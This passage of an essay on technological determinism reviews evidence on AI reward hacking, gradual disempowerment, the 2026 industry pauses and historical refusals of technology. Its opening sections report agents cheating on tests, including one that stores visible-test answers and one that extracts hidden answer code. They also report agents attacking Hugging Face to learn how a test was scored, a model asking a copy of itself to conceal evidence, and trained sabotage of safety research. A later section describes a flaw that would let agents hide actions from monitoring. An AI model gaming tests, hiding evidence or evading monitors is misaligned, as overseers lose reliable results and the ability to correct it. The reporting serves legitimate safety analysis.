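METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The wording of a task can affect how often the model cheats, so the rate isn't a fixed property of the model. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

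The problem extends beyond one company. In METR's study of models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agents cheated in at least 16% of the apparently successful runs on tasks that take people eight hours or more, according to URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026).

Two groups of researchers have built tests to measure the behaviour directly, and their results seem to conflict. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a file reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, but not the tests that combined features as a real user would. For a database, for example, the visible tests checked joining tables and grouping rows one at a time, and the hidden tests checked both together.

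Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but Anthropic's agent Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks of under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks of over 25,000. Giving the agents more attempts did not reliably close the gap. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the answers to the visible tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but in *ImpossibleBench* (2025), stronger models generally cheated more.

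These findings can be reconciled. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, but an agent can also fail the hidden tests because it tried and failed to build a working database. *ImpossibleBench* uses tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. A more capable model is better both at doing a task and at finding a way around it. Which it does depends partly on how hard the task is compared with the cheat.

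In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a security test hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and METR concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the test was scored, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

These failures are serious, but they still occur within a task. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions in order to finish the task, or to appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, though, METR knew of no case in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The evidence so far is mostly about agents trying to pass tests, and anyone who expects optimisation to make every machine seek power has to explain why.

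Reward hacking can affect a model's behaviour on other tasks. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model which had learned to cheat on programming tasks also tried to sabotage safety research in 12% of the trials that offered the chance. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting removed most of the wider misbehaviour, although the model still cheated. The researchers had taught the model ways to cheat, so the 12% figure does not estimate how often ordinary products would attempt sabotage.

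### Can developers give AI a better purpose?

Developers of modern language models use much richer measures than the bottle factory's single count, and this is the strongest reply to the claim that AI must drift from what people want. In the usual method, people choose the answer they prefer from each pair. A program learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the model to produce answers that the program rates highly. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an ordinary model more than a hundred times its size.

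Developers can also give a model written principles. In a method that Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles, and then judges which of two answers follows them better. A developer can include honesty or a user's privacy in the list without having to express it as a number, which would not have been possible with Wiener's factory.

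Marklund and colleagues would still call both methods proxies. Human approval is a better guide to a good answer than its word count, but people also approve of flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o and found that the model had become excessively agreeable, praising foolish plans and validating users' anger. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users, and withdrew the update within days. The episode is evidence for both sides. A better measure of what people liked still left out what was good for them, but the company corrected the mistake quickly because it was obvious and reversible.

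Research on such corrections is also speeding up. In an August 2026 study, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues used AI systems as automated researchers and reported that the systems mitigated all ten targeted failures. If that result holds up more widely, the skill that lets a system find loopholes may also help developers close them. But a mitigated failure can still occur, and people can only assign automated researchers to failures they have thought of. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually fix a particular fault once they know about it, but worry that there are too many possible faults to list in advance.

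Goodhart's law applies to safety tests too. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would worry more about a later model that showed much less misbehaviour, in case training had taught it to avoid detection. OpenAI's reports included a case of the model trying to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR therefore approves of OpenAI's decision not to penalise a model for what it writes in its private reasoning. If developers trained a model until its reasoning looked harmless, they could no longer learn much by reading it.

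The evidence about single systems therefore supports the claim that AI systems drift from what people want when their targets leave something out, they are capable enough to exploit the omission, and people notice too late. This can happen even if efficiency is not harmful in itself, and developers have reduced the drift in some cases by choosing a better target.

### Gradual disempowerment

An essay on the website Wisdom of Crowds calls this subject one of technology's "easy problems", because it is a matter of finding out what the systems will do. The harder problem, according to the essay, is that people are drawn to new powers and punished for falling behind rivals, so they may build what they know they shouldn't. The coding evidence suggests that the first problem is harder than "easy" implies. But even a society that solved it for individual systems could still face the pressure to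 build ones it shouldn't.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, gives the most detailed account of how this drift could happen. It first explains why large institutions have served people as well as they have. Voters and customers can deliberately influence governments and companies, but these institutions have also depended on people to function. Companies needed workers and customers with wages to spend. Governments needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse to cooperate, so even a ruler who cared nothing for his subjects had reason to keep them healthy and fairly content.

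If AI can do people's work more cheaply, governments have less reason to listen to their citizens. Each company or ministry that replaces its staff may be making a sensible decision, and those that hold back may lose business or influence to those that don't. If a government gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages, a strike that halves wages cuts its revenue by 30%. Once AI companies supply most of the revenue and taxes on wages only 10%, the same strike cuts it by 5%. Citizens can still vote, but they have less leverage if the government ignores them.

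Kulveit and colleagues think that losses in one area would speed up losses in others. Companies with more economic power can lobby for friendlier laws, and governments can use AI to shape public opinion and watch dissenters. People might also turn to AI for company, news and art, so that culture would depend less on what people make for one another. They argue that the process could eventually become irreversible without any system cheating or seeking power. This is Dafoe's kind of selection applied to institutions, in which those that rely least on people would gradually outgrow the rest.

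The link between need and rights has some historical support. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and many women over 30 in 1918, after a war that had depended on both. But women in New Zealand won the vote in 1893 without such a war, and rich countries today spend heavily on pensioners who neither fight nor work. Pensioners can vote, their children expect to grow old, and many people think it would be wrong to abandon them. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that working taxpayers still pay for the pensions. Nobody has yet observed a country in which hardly anyone's work was needed.

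The nearest precedent is a government that gets its money from oil and needs little from its citizens. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tended to go with less democratic government. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and concluded in 2011 that dependence on oil and minerals had not made them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross answered in 2014 that the harmful effect appeared only after the 1970s, when governments had taken control of their oil from foreign companies. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. On this evidence, a government that needs its people less is more likely to neglect them if the country's institutions were already weak, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

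Economists also doubt that people would run out of useful work. Noah Smith argued in 2024 that as long as computing power is limited, owners will use it where its advantage is greatest and pay people to do the rest, even if AI could do everything better. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because an hour of her typing costs her an hour of legal fees. By this argument there would still be jobs, but they might not pay enough to live on. If a new data centre can earn more from a field than a farmer can, the prices of land and food may rise faster than the farmer's wages.

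Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raised a different objection when the paper appeared. He doubted that this kind of failure was plausible if developers could make each system follow its designers' intentions at little extra cost. On this view, people who owned capable and obedient systems could ask them where the economy was heading and instruct them to protect their owners' interests. The owners could stay in charge without working, just as shareholders can control a factory without working in it.

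This objection is strong against any version of the argument in which people lose control because they don't understand what is happening, but weaker against versions in which competition causes the loss. In the game between North and South, both rulers foresaw the result perfectly and adopted the expensive army anyway. Good advice lets each player foresee the result and might help them agree on a way to avoid it, but it doesn't change what each gains by moving first. It also offers little to people who own neither AI systems nor shares and currently have only their work to bargain with.

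I find the mechanism believable but the predicted outcome much less certain. Kulveit and colleagues show how a useful protection could weaken, and give reasons to expect competition to weaken it further. They don't show that law, voting and ownership would fail without it, and their argument covers so many institutions over so long a period that almost any present trend could seem to fit.

### What a power station cannot do

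Ellul described the modern human being as a device that merely records results. This was unfair to surgeons and their patients, but it is a fairly accurate description of the procedure that trains an AI system, which keeps whatever scores best, regardless of what the designer had in mind. At this small scale, step 3 of the critics' argument, that selection goes on whatever anyone intends, is close to literally true until somebody changes the score or stops the training.

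Step 2, the claim about efficiency alone, fits less well. An agent that stores the answers to its tests passes them efficiently but produces a program that nobody can use. Its developer would call that a failure and want it fixed. Such faults come from the measure, but competition may still lead a company to sell a model before its engineers have fixed them.

The older critics also had to account for technology's lack of a will. Motorways and power networks don't pursue anything, so Winner treated the living machine in Forster's story as a symbol of people's own surrendered powers. An AI agent may have no feelings or desires, but it can pursue a target and look for another route when it meets an obstacle. Kateb's joke about machines with a volition of their own therefore no longer settles whether machines can pursue goals, although the targets still come from training that people designed.

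This changes how people can correct a mistake. When the authorities on the Rhine decided that they wanted salmon as well as electricity, engineers added fish passes to the dams. Unlike a dam, a capable AI system might look for a way to pass inspection without meeting a new requirement, so the people who add the requirement also have to check that the system has actually met it. They can tell the system in ordinary language why the requirement matters, an advantage the dam builders lacked, but tests can only partly reveal how far it acts on the explanation when nobody is checking.

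## Can a society slow or refuse a technology that gives an advantage?

A company that cannot check whether its AI agents obey a new rule could decide not to build them, but if its rivals build similar agents anyway, it loses customers without keeping such agents out of use. The founders of Mechanize, an American start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, have turned this worry into a general theory of history. In *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), they argued that people can delay an important technology but can't do without it. This is the most confident recent version of step 3, the claim that selection for efficiency continues whatever anyone intends.

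### The stream and the valley

Barnett and colleagues think societies will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, because physics limits what works and economic incentives push people towards it. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which still reaches the bottom even if people put barriers in its way.

Their first evidence is simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to make aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both ran jet engines in the spring of 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. AI seems to fit the pattern, since the computing power needed to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020 and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

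Societies that had no contact with each other also developed similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately from Europe for more than 10,000 years, yet they had irrigation, street grids, the number zero, currency, tax officials and a professional army. Barnett and colleagues conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. This is Ellul's "one best way", supported by better evidence than his example of axes.

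Barnett and colleagues then discuss bans. Catholic monarchs failed to control the printing press, Britain failed to keep its industrial machinery from foreigners, and the United States failed to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. Americans did nearly stop building nuclear power stations, but coal and gas could do the same job. Barnett and colleagues therefore consider nuclear weapons the real test, because nothing else is as powerful, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. They admit that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but argue that a country would wait decades for any benefit from clones and that cloning has been feasible for only about one generation.

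They argue that AI offers a large advantage quickly and in almost every kind of work. They also reject the hope that AI will remain a tool that helps workers. Someone still has to be in the room to use a better vacuum cleaner, but a factory could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms.

Mechanize's founders welcome the kind of development Ellul feared. They expect it to bring medical cures, longer lives and greater happiness, and write that "we should be glad". The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Earlier in 2025, Barnett guessed that there was a one-in-three chance that wages would fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. The company expects people to live well on redistributed wealth instead of wages.

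A financial interest doesn't make an argument wrong, but the invitation to engineers makes sense only if hiring them can make automation arrive sooner. If people can speed it up, other people can presumably delay it, and a few years might matter as much to someone working on safety as to someone waiting for a cure.

### What simultaneous invention proves

Suppose ten teams are working on an invention, and each has a 20% chance of success in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. It is still 87% if one team drops out, but falls to 20% if nine do. Simultaneous invention is good evidence that a single conscientious inventor can do little to stop a technology, but it provides very little evidence about what would happen if most inventors stopped together.

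Hall and Héroult also worked under similar conditions, since both had studied the same chemistry and the dynamo had recently made large amounts of electricity affordable. People can change such conditions. Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, points out that Google published the design behind today's language models when keeping it secret might have paid better, and that OpenAI began as a non-profit funded by donations. He thinks choices like these brought general AI decades closer. "Decades" is a guess. Computing power first became sufficient to train GPT-4 in 2020, but this doesn't refute him, because nobody had to spend the money to train it two years later.

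Drago also disputes the claim that isolated societies converge on the same technologies. Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the things that civilisations developed independently. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but built no carts or potter's wheels, even though the Maya laid paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long. Some historians attribute this to a lack of animals suited to pulling carts. Drago answers that people can push a wheelbarrow, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. Whatever the reason, people who understood the wheel went many centuries without putting it to practical use.

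Mexico got carts because Spain conquered it, with the help of steel, horses, local allies and smallpox. This supports Dafoe's view that competition limits which technologies can last, but it is poor evidence that every society would have found the same technologies if left alone.

A determinist could reply that ancient societies don't count. *No True Scotland*, an essay on the history of technology, examines five ways of deciding which civilisations were properly technological and finds no principled way to exclude the awkward cases. If a civilisation must by definition have monuments, roads and a standing army, the fact that all civilisations have them proves nothing. Cahokia, a large settlement near modern St Louis, had a complex hierarchy without writing. The essay accepts that recent societies are usually a better guide to our own. This concession is important because trade and war now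 connect all the major powers, and few of them could expect to go three centuries without facing an invader like Cortés.

### Bans that failed and a theory that can't

The failed bans are weaker evidence than they seem, because the governments that imposed them wanted to use the technology themselves and keep its advantages from others, who did not cooperate. Britain outlawed exports of machinery so that it could go on using the machines while its rivals did without. The American government wanted strong encryption for itself, and Catholic monarchs printed books while censoring other people's. Even attempts of this kind can cause long delays. Chinese silk makers kept their methods from Europe until about AD 550, thousands of years after they began raising silkworms.

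Nuclear weapons are a fairer test, and the result is mixed. No treaty has abolished them, but most of the countries able to build them have not done so. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. Nine countries have the weapons today, and the arsenals are far smaller than in 1986. Japan, Germany and South Korea could have built bombs and have not, but they rely on American protection, which gives them much of the benefit without owning the weapons.

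Drago complains that the theory can't be tested. The theory first holds that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies regardless of its choices. Later it covers only those that offer "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", and it allows that people may delay or regulate even these. If a society refuses a technology, a determinist can always say that the advantage must have been too small. To avoid this, someone would have to estimate the advantage before knowing whether the society would refuse.

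Such an estimate is difficult because refusing a technology also stops people from improving it. Solar power cost far more than coal power for decades. Governments subsidised solar panels, manufacturers learned to make them more cheaply as sales grew, and they now compete with fossil fuels in much of the world. Drago puts renewables at close to half of electricity production, but the world share is about a third. Still, if governments had refused to pay for solar power in 1980, people might now consider it an inferior technology and see no loss in having refused it.

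The theory also treats people's ability to act together as fixed. In 1850 no government could have watched a rival's missile sites from space or joined a treaty with nearly every other country, as governments later did with the Montreal Protocol. Governments can now check on one another more easily, which won't make every agreement possible but does make past failures a doubtful guide to what they can agree on.

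### What did people give up?

Delaying, redirecting and refusing a technology are different things. People delay a technology when they adopt it later than they could have. They redirect it when they develop a safer or more agreeable way to get much of the same benefit, as with solar power. They refuse it when they do without the benefit. Nobody can prove that a refusal is permanent, so the cases below show only how long each refusal has lasted.

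| Technology | Advantage given up | Length of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Genetic copies of chosen people, after a wait of about two decades | About 30 years since Dolly the sheep |
| Supersonic airliners | Three or four hours on an Atlantic crossing, at a high price | No airline service since 2003 |
| Biological weapons | A cheap means of mass killing, for a country that already had nuclear weapons | Since 1969 in the United States |
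| Cars, grid electricity and home telephones among the Amish | Time, comfort and some farm output | About a century |

In 1996, Scottish scientists used 277 reconstructed eggs to produce one cloned lamb, Dolly. A similar success rate in people would mean many miscarriages and probably some badly deformed children. Many countries banned human cloning within a few years. The technical obstacle has since shrunk, and Chinese researchers cloned monkeys in 2018, but thirty years after Dolly there is still no confirmed human clone. Breeders do clone champion polo ponies, which suggests that people would find uses for human cloning if law and disgust did not prevent it. Barnett and colleagues are right that we can infer little from this about technologies with fast returns, but many people who worry about AI would be delighted with a thirty-year delay.

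The supersonic airliner is a poor example of a society giving up an advantage, because it was a doubtful business that protesters and officials made worse. In 1964 the American government subjected Oklahoma City to 1,253 sonic booms over six months, and by the end about a quarter of the residents said they couldn't learn to live with them. In 1973, two years after Congress stopped paying for an American supersonic airliner, regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land. Britain and France went ahead with Concorde. It crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours but used so much fuel per passenger that only two airlines ever flew it regularly. In 2025 President Trump ordered the regulator to lift the American ban, and the refusal may end once somebody builds a quieter and cheaper aircraft.

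Biological weapons are a harder case because a rival cheated. By the late 1960s, American tests had shown that germs could work as weapons over large areas, but President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969. His advisers argued that nuclear weapons already deterred an attack, and that perfecting a cheap way to kill millions would mainly help countries that could not afford nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 then banned biological weapons for countries that joined, but it did not provide for inspections.

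The Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly enlarged its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992. The treaty failed to restrain a determined government that nobody could inspect. But the United States did not rebuild its arsenal, and it suffered no defeat as a result. Nixon's advisers had reasoned much as Oppenheimer's committee did about the hydrogen bomb in 1949, but Nixon accepted their advice, while Truman had rejected the committee's.

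The Amish, a Christian group of about 400,000 people in North America, come closest to choosing technologies by their effect on a way of life. Each local congregation keeps a set of rules, and its members discuss whether a new device would weaken the community. Many congregations forbid owning a car but allow members to hire one with a driver. Some keep a telephone in a shed at the end of the lane, where a farmer can call the vet but won't spend the evening talking. Others refuse electricity from the public grid and run workshop tools on compressed air. Much of this redirects how technology is used, which takes considerable ingenuity.

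The Amish population doubles roughly every twenty years, because families are large and most of the children stay. So a group can give up a great deal of efficiency and still grow. But the Amish live inside a powerful country that protects them. They don't need their own army or drug industry, and in 1972 the Supreme Court exempted their children from compulsory schooling after about age fourteen. A whole country that adopted their rules would have to find such protection elsewhere.

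Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) argues that people have often delayed, abandoned or never built strategically promising technologies that contemporaries thought inevitable. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has collected about 160 possible cases, though he says that many need further investigation. Some will probably turn out to be engineering failures, which a fair count would have to separate from technologies that people rejected. The electric car, for example, lost to the petrol engine a century ago at least partly because batteries were poor, and it returned when they improved.

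### The AI companies call for a slower pace

The lasting cases of slowing or refusing a technology involved an advantage that was slow to arrive, doubtful, or available in some other way. The companies building the most capable AI systems believe that their advantage is none of these, so their behaviour in 2026 is a useful test.

In February Anthropic rewrote the policy that governs its development of dangerous models. It had previously pledged to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is the same reasoning as North's in the game. The change shows that one of the companies most concerned about safety was unwilling to promise a long pause alone, though it does not prove that such a pause was impossible.

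In July, a letter called for "Pacing the Frontier". In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the lull to a motor race under a yellow flag, when every driver slows down behind a safety car. He acknowledged that the comparison was flawed because the AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

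On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the industry must slow the improvement of its models. According to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, his reasons were the growing use of AI to build better AI and the attack on Hugging Face. He believed that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and that governments then seek an agreement with China. Anthropic committed to the first proposal, the only one it could carry out alone.

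Within nine hours, the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right (Financial Express, 2026, *We must slow the pace*). Others suspected a commercial motive. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggested that a costly race for the biggest model may not be the best way to sell AI. That may be right, and a slowdown that also saves money would be easier to keep up, but it would be weaker evidence that companies can give up an advantage.

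The governments were less willing. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese response called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". Later that month, Trump said the United States would not slow down. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors. The companies signed voluntarily, and nobody can enforce the accord in court. Such an accord can help honest companies reassure one another, but it doesn't change what a company gains by breaking the agreement.

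### From October to December

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. It resumed training on 1 October after a security overhaul, in which it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in an earlier review, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

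The race among AI companies had not stopped. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic released new models on 9 November and listed its shares on the Nasdaq ten days later.

In the most deliberate pause so far, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei (2026) announced the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to the passage reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, no safety incident prompted the decision, and six weeks is "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more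 than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

If Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival was three months, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of it. Against a Chinese rival six to twelve months behind, the delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead. But Amodei had hoped in September for a year or two, and even one year is almost nine times as long as six weeks.

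The pause was also partial, since smaller research projects continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to working on safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were following them. This redirection within one company may matter more than the six-week pause if the engineers stay in their new roles.

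Anthropic also began waiting 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to help develop more capable ones. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days, to give people time to study each model before companies use it to help build its successor. If a company trained a new model every 26 weeks and could make no progress towards the next one during the wait, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 28 weeks, or by about 8%, and a 90-day wait to nearly 39 weeks, or by about half. The real effect would be smaller, since researchers could keep working with the previous model.

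Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence. Critics of Amodei's plan replied that it would give the regulator great power and let the largest companies write rules that their smaller competitors could not afford to follow. By early December, Congress had enacted neither proposal.

### Control, or a short stop?

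Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how outsiders could know that Anthropic's delay happened. Only the company knew the original date, and only the company will decide when its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in a document it filed on 26 October. The post accepts that the company probably did delay something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but index funds were also due to buy them that day, so the rise doesn't show what investors thought of the delay.

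The pauses do show that companies can control their own training for a few weeks at a time. OpenAI paused mostly to make repairs, which does not suggest that it might give up the technology. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of restraint because it was not a response to an accident. The company also held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei wrote in October that it had probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead as a result. Anthropic remained among the leaders afterwards, so a company with a lead can give up some of it for the sake of caution and survive.

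Amodei thinks restraint can also bring an advantage, through what he calls a "race to the top". Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Those companies then become more interested in the practice. The mechanism is plausible when the practice is easy to adopt and hard-to-hire researchers care about it. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects that Anthropic can lead this race only by staying near the front of the race to build more capable systems, which encourages everybody to build them sooner.

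We can't tell from the events of 2026 how long a developer could stop, because none tried to stop for long. They may have been unable to, or they may have thought a few weeks were enough. The evidence for a limit comes mainly from what the companies said they feared, and a company has reasons to exaggerate how little choice it has, as McNamara's generals and Winner's bureaucrats did. A better test will come if Anthropic is still dissatisfied in January while Google and OpenAI are releasing new models.

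Redirecting technology has been tried less. Drago wants developers to build AI that makes workers more productive and belongs to them, and he expects a huge market among people who are afraid of losing their jobs. His own company, Workshop Labs, works on such systems, so he also has a commercial interest. Chess is a discouraging precedent. For some years a strong player with a computer could beat a computer playing alone, but the programs improved until the human partner added little. Many jobs differ from chess because customers want a person, or because somebody must take responsibility. But solar power needed decades of subsidy before it could compete, and no government has offered similar support for AI that keeps people employed.

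Nobody with the power to refuse advanced AI has tried to, so no such refusal has failed. Amodei calls stopping development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first, and Mechanize's founders could quote him in their support. Nixon could give up germ weapons without trusting Moscow because he had a nuclear arsenal to fall back on. Washington and Beijing don't yet have a comparable safeguard that would let them refuse the most capable AI systems. Each would need either a defence that still worked if the other side cheated or a way to catch the cheating early.

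## What could keep technology tied to human ends?

If the United States and China could check each other's AI systems, they might stop racing, but they still wouldn't have decided what AI is for. Critics of technology have mostly worked on that question. Some ask people to leave part of their power unused. Others propose a new standard for judging technology, giving more people a say in its design, or limits on its size and speed. A proposal that corrects a bad measure may do nothing about competition, so it matters which cause of the harm each proposal addresses.

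### Leaving power unused

Ellul called his own remedy "non-power". Unlike a powerless person, someone who practises non-power could act but chooses not to, even if acting would save his life. Ellul worked on the idea in the 1970s, and his family and several scholars later assembled his essays and notes into a book, *Theology and Technique* (2024). Rognon's *Theology of Technique* (2024) gives everyday examples, such as limiting the speed of one's car, refusing to compete at work and teaching children to cooperate.

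Ellul thought people had come to treat technique as sacred and would sacrifice almost anything to it. He wanted them to keep using it, but to treat it as an ordinary means again. For example, a driver who keeps his car but goes slower than he could reminds himself that he does not have to use all the speed he has.

Ellul refused to defend non-power by its results. He thought people who justify non-violence by pointing to Gandhi's success have already accepted efficiency as their standard, and will turn to violence when it seems to work better. He admitted that non-power "is not efficient" and thought it could challenge technique only for this reason. If efficiency itself is to blame, his position is consistent, but it gives an unbeliever little reason to join him. In *Perspectives on Our Age*, Ellul argued that people could escape technique only through something outside the human world,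 which he found in Christ. That seems too strong, since a cyclist with no religion may refuse an undetectable drug simply because he thinks cheating is wrong.

But the cyclist will probably lose. He can accept defeat for himself, but a defence minister who practised non-power would be accepting it for millions of people who had not agreed to it. The ancient Greeks, whose technical restraint Ellul attributed partly to the virtue of self-control, lost their independence to Rome in 146 BC.

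It is also unclear what private refusals are supposed to achieve. According to *Ellul and Technique*, Ellul held that particular choices no longer matter much and that people need a global change of habits or values, which is hard to reconcile with Rognon's slow driver. The New Atlantis explains that Ellul deliberately offered no programme of reform because he thought such programmes exaggerate people's ability to redesign their societies. Caraco (2026), in *Jacques Ellul*, reads him as guiding individuals more than groups, and as urging people to stay clear-headed when others present a technology as inevitable. Staying clear-headed could still have large effects where people adopt a technology only because they expect everyone else to.

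Borgmann's remedy was more domestic. He recommended "focal practices", such as cooking and eating together or going for a run, which people do regularly for their own sake and which give the rest of the day a centre. Regularity matters because it settles the choice in advance. On almost any evening a tired parent will prefer a ready meal to cooking, so a family that decides afresh each day will rarely cook, even if everyone would rather have a life with shared meals.

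This corrects an incomplete measure inside the home, where people count the effort of one evening and overlook what many evenings add up to. But a nurse on rotating shifts can't be home at seven every evening, however determined she is. Borgmann partly allowed for this by proposing that governments support a local, labour-intensive sector alongside the automated one. Such a sector would need customers willing to pay more, or taxpayers willing to cover the difference.

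### A different standard

The philosopher Hans Jonas, a former student of Heidegger, wanted people to judge technology by its effect on future generations. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that earlier ethics dealt mainly with contemporaries whose actions had a short reach. Modern technology can harm people born centuries from now, who have no political or economic power today. He therefore asked people to act only in ways compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". The word "genuine" rules out a future in which people survive but can no longer take responsibility for anything.

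When forecasts of a technology's distant effects conflict, Jonas would give the worse one more weight. He reasoned that people may gamble with their own fortunes but not with the existence of humanity. He would therefore reject even a 0.1% chance of killing everyone, whatever the benefit, whereas ordinary cost-benefit analysis weights each outcome by its probability and so can justify that risk if the benefit is big enough.

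His rule takes into account people whom present measures leave out, but it gives no guidance when both choices could end in disaster. A country that closes its nuclear power stations for fear of an accident may burn more coal. Amodei's main reason for not stopping AI is also a forecast of a bad outcome, that authoritarian states might build it first. Nor does the rule help when nobody has forecast the harm, as happened with CFCs. *From Risk Management to Democratic Governance of the Development of Technique* draws on Ellul to similarly criticize officials who claim to keep technological risks within reasonable limits when some of those risks are still unknown.

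Jonas also doubted that voters would accept the necessary sacrifices and considered whether a well-meaning autocracy might do better. But autocracies can also cause severe environmental damage. The Soviet government, which did not need voters' approval, drained most of the Aral Sea to irrigate cotton.

Chinese philosophers of technology have looked for a standard in the idea of *dao*, the way. In a 2009 book whose title means *Between Dao and Technique*, Wang Qian argues that dao should govern technique, meaning that people should seek a way of working that keeps the user, the tool, the material, society and nature in harmony. The classic illustration is another story from the *Zhuangzi*, in which a cook tells his lord that he cares about dao, which goes beyond skill. He cuts through the gaps between the joints, so his knife is still sharp after nineteen years and thousands of oxen, while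 an ordinary cook hacks at the bone and needs a new knife every month.

Unlike the gardener with his jug, the cook is extremely efficient, at least in the number of oxen he can cut up with one knife. The story suggests that efficiency can come from paying close attention to a thing, so people who follow dao don't have to accept meagre results.

Yuk Hui, a philosopher from Hong Kong, built a broader theory from such material in *The Question Concerning Technology in China* (2016). He coined the word "cosmotechnics" for the way a culture's technical activities join its view of the universe to its view of what is right. In traditional Chinese medicine, for example, the ideas that explain an illness also describe a well-ordered life. Hui concludes that there has never been one universal technology, and that people could develop several kinds in the future. He doesn't want China simply to return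 to its past, and he warns that appeals to tradition can feed nationalism.

Both philosophers judge a method by more than its yield, so their views address the explanation that blames efficiency itself. But neither gives an engineer much help with a hard choice. At Dujiangyan in Sichuan, an irrigation system from the third century BC divides a river with an artificial island instead of damming it, and it still waters a large plain. In 2003 the authorities dropped a plan for a dam beside it after a public outcry, but they went on to finish a much larger dam a few miles upstream.

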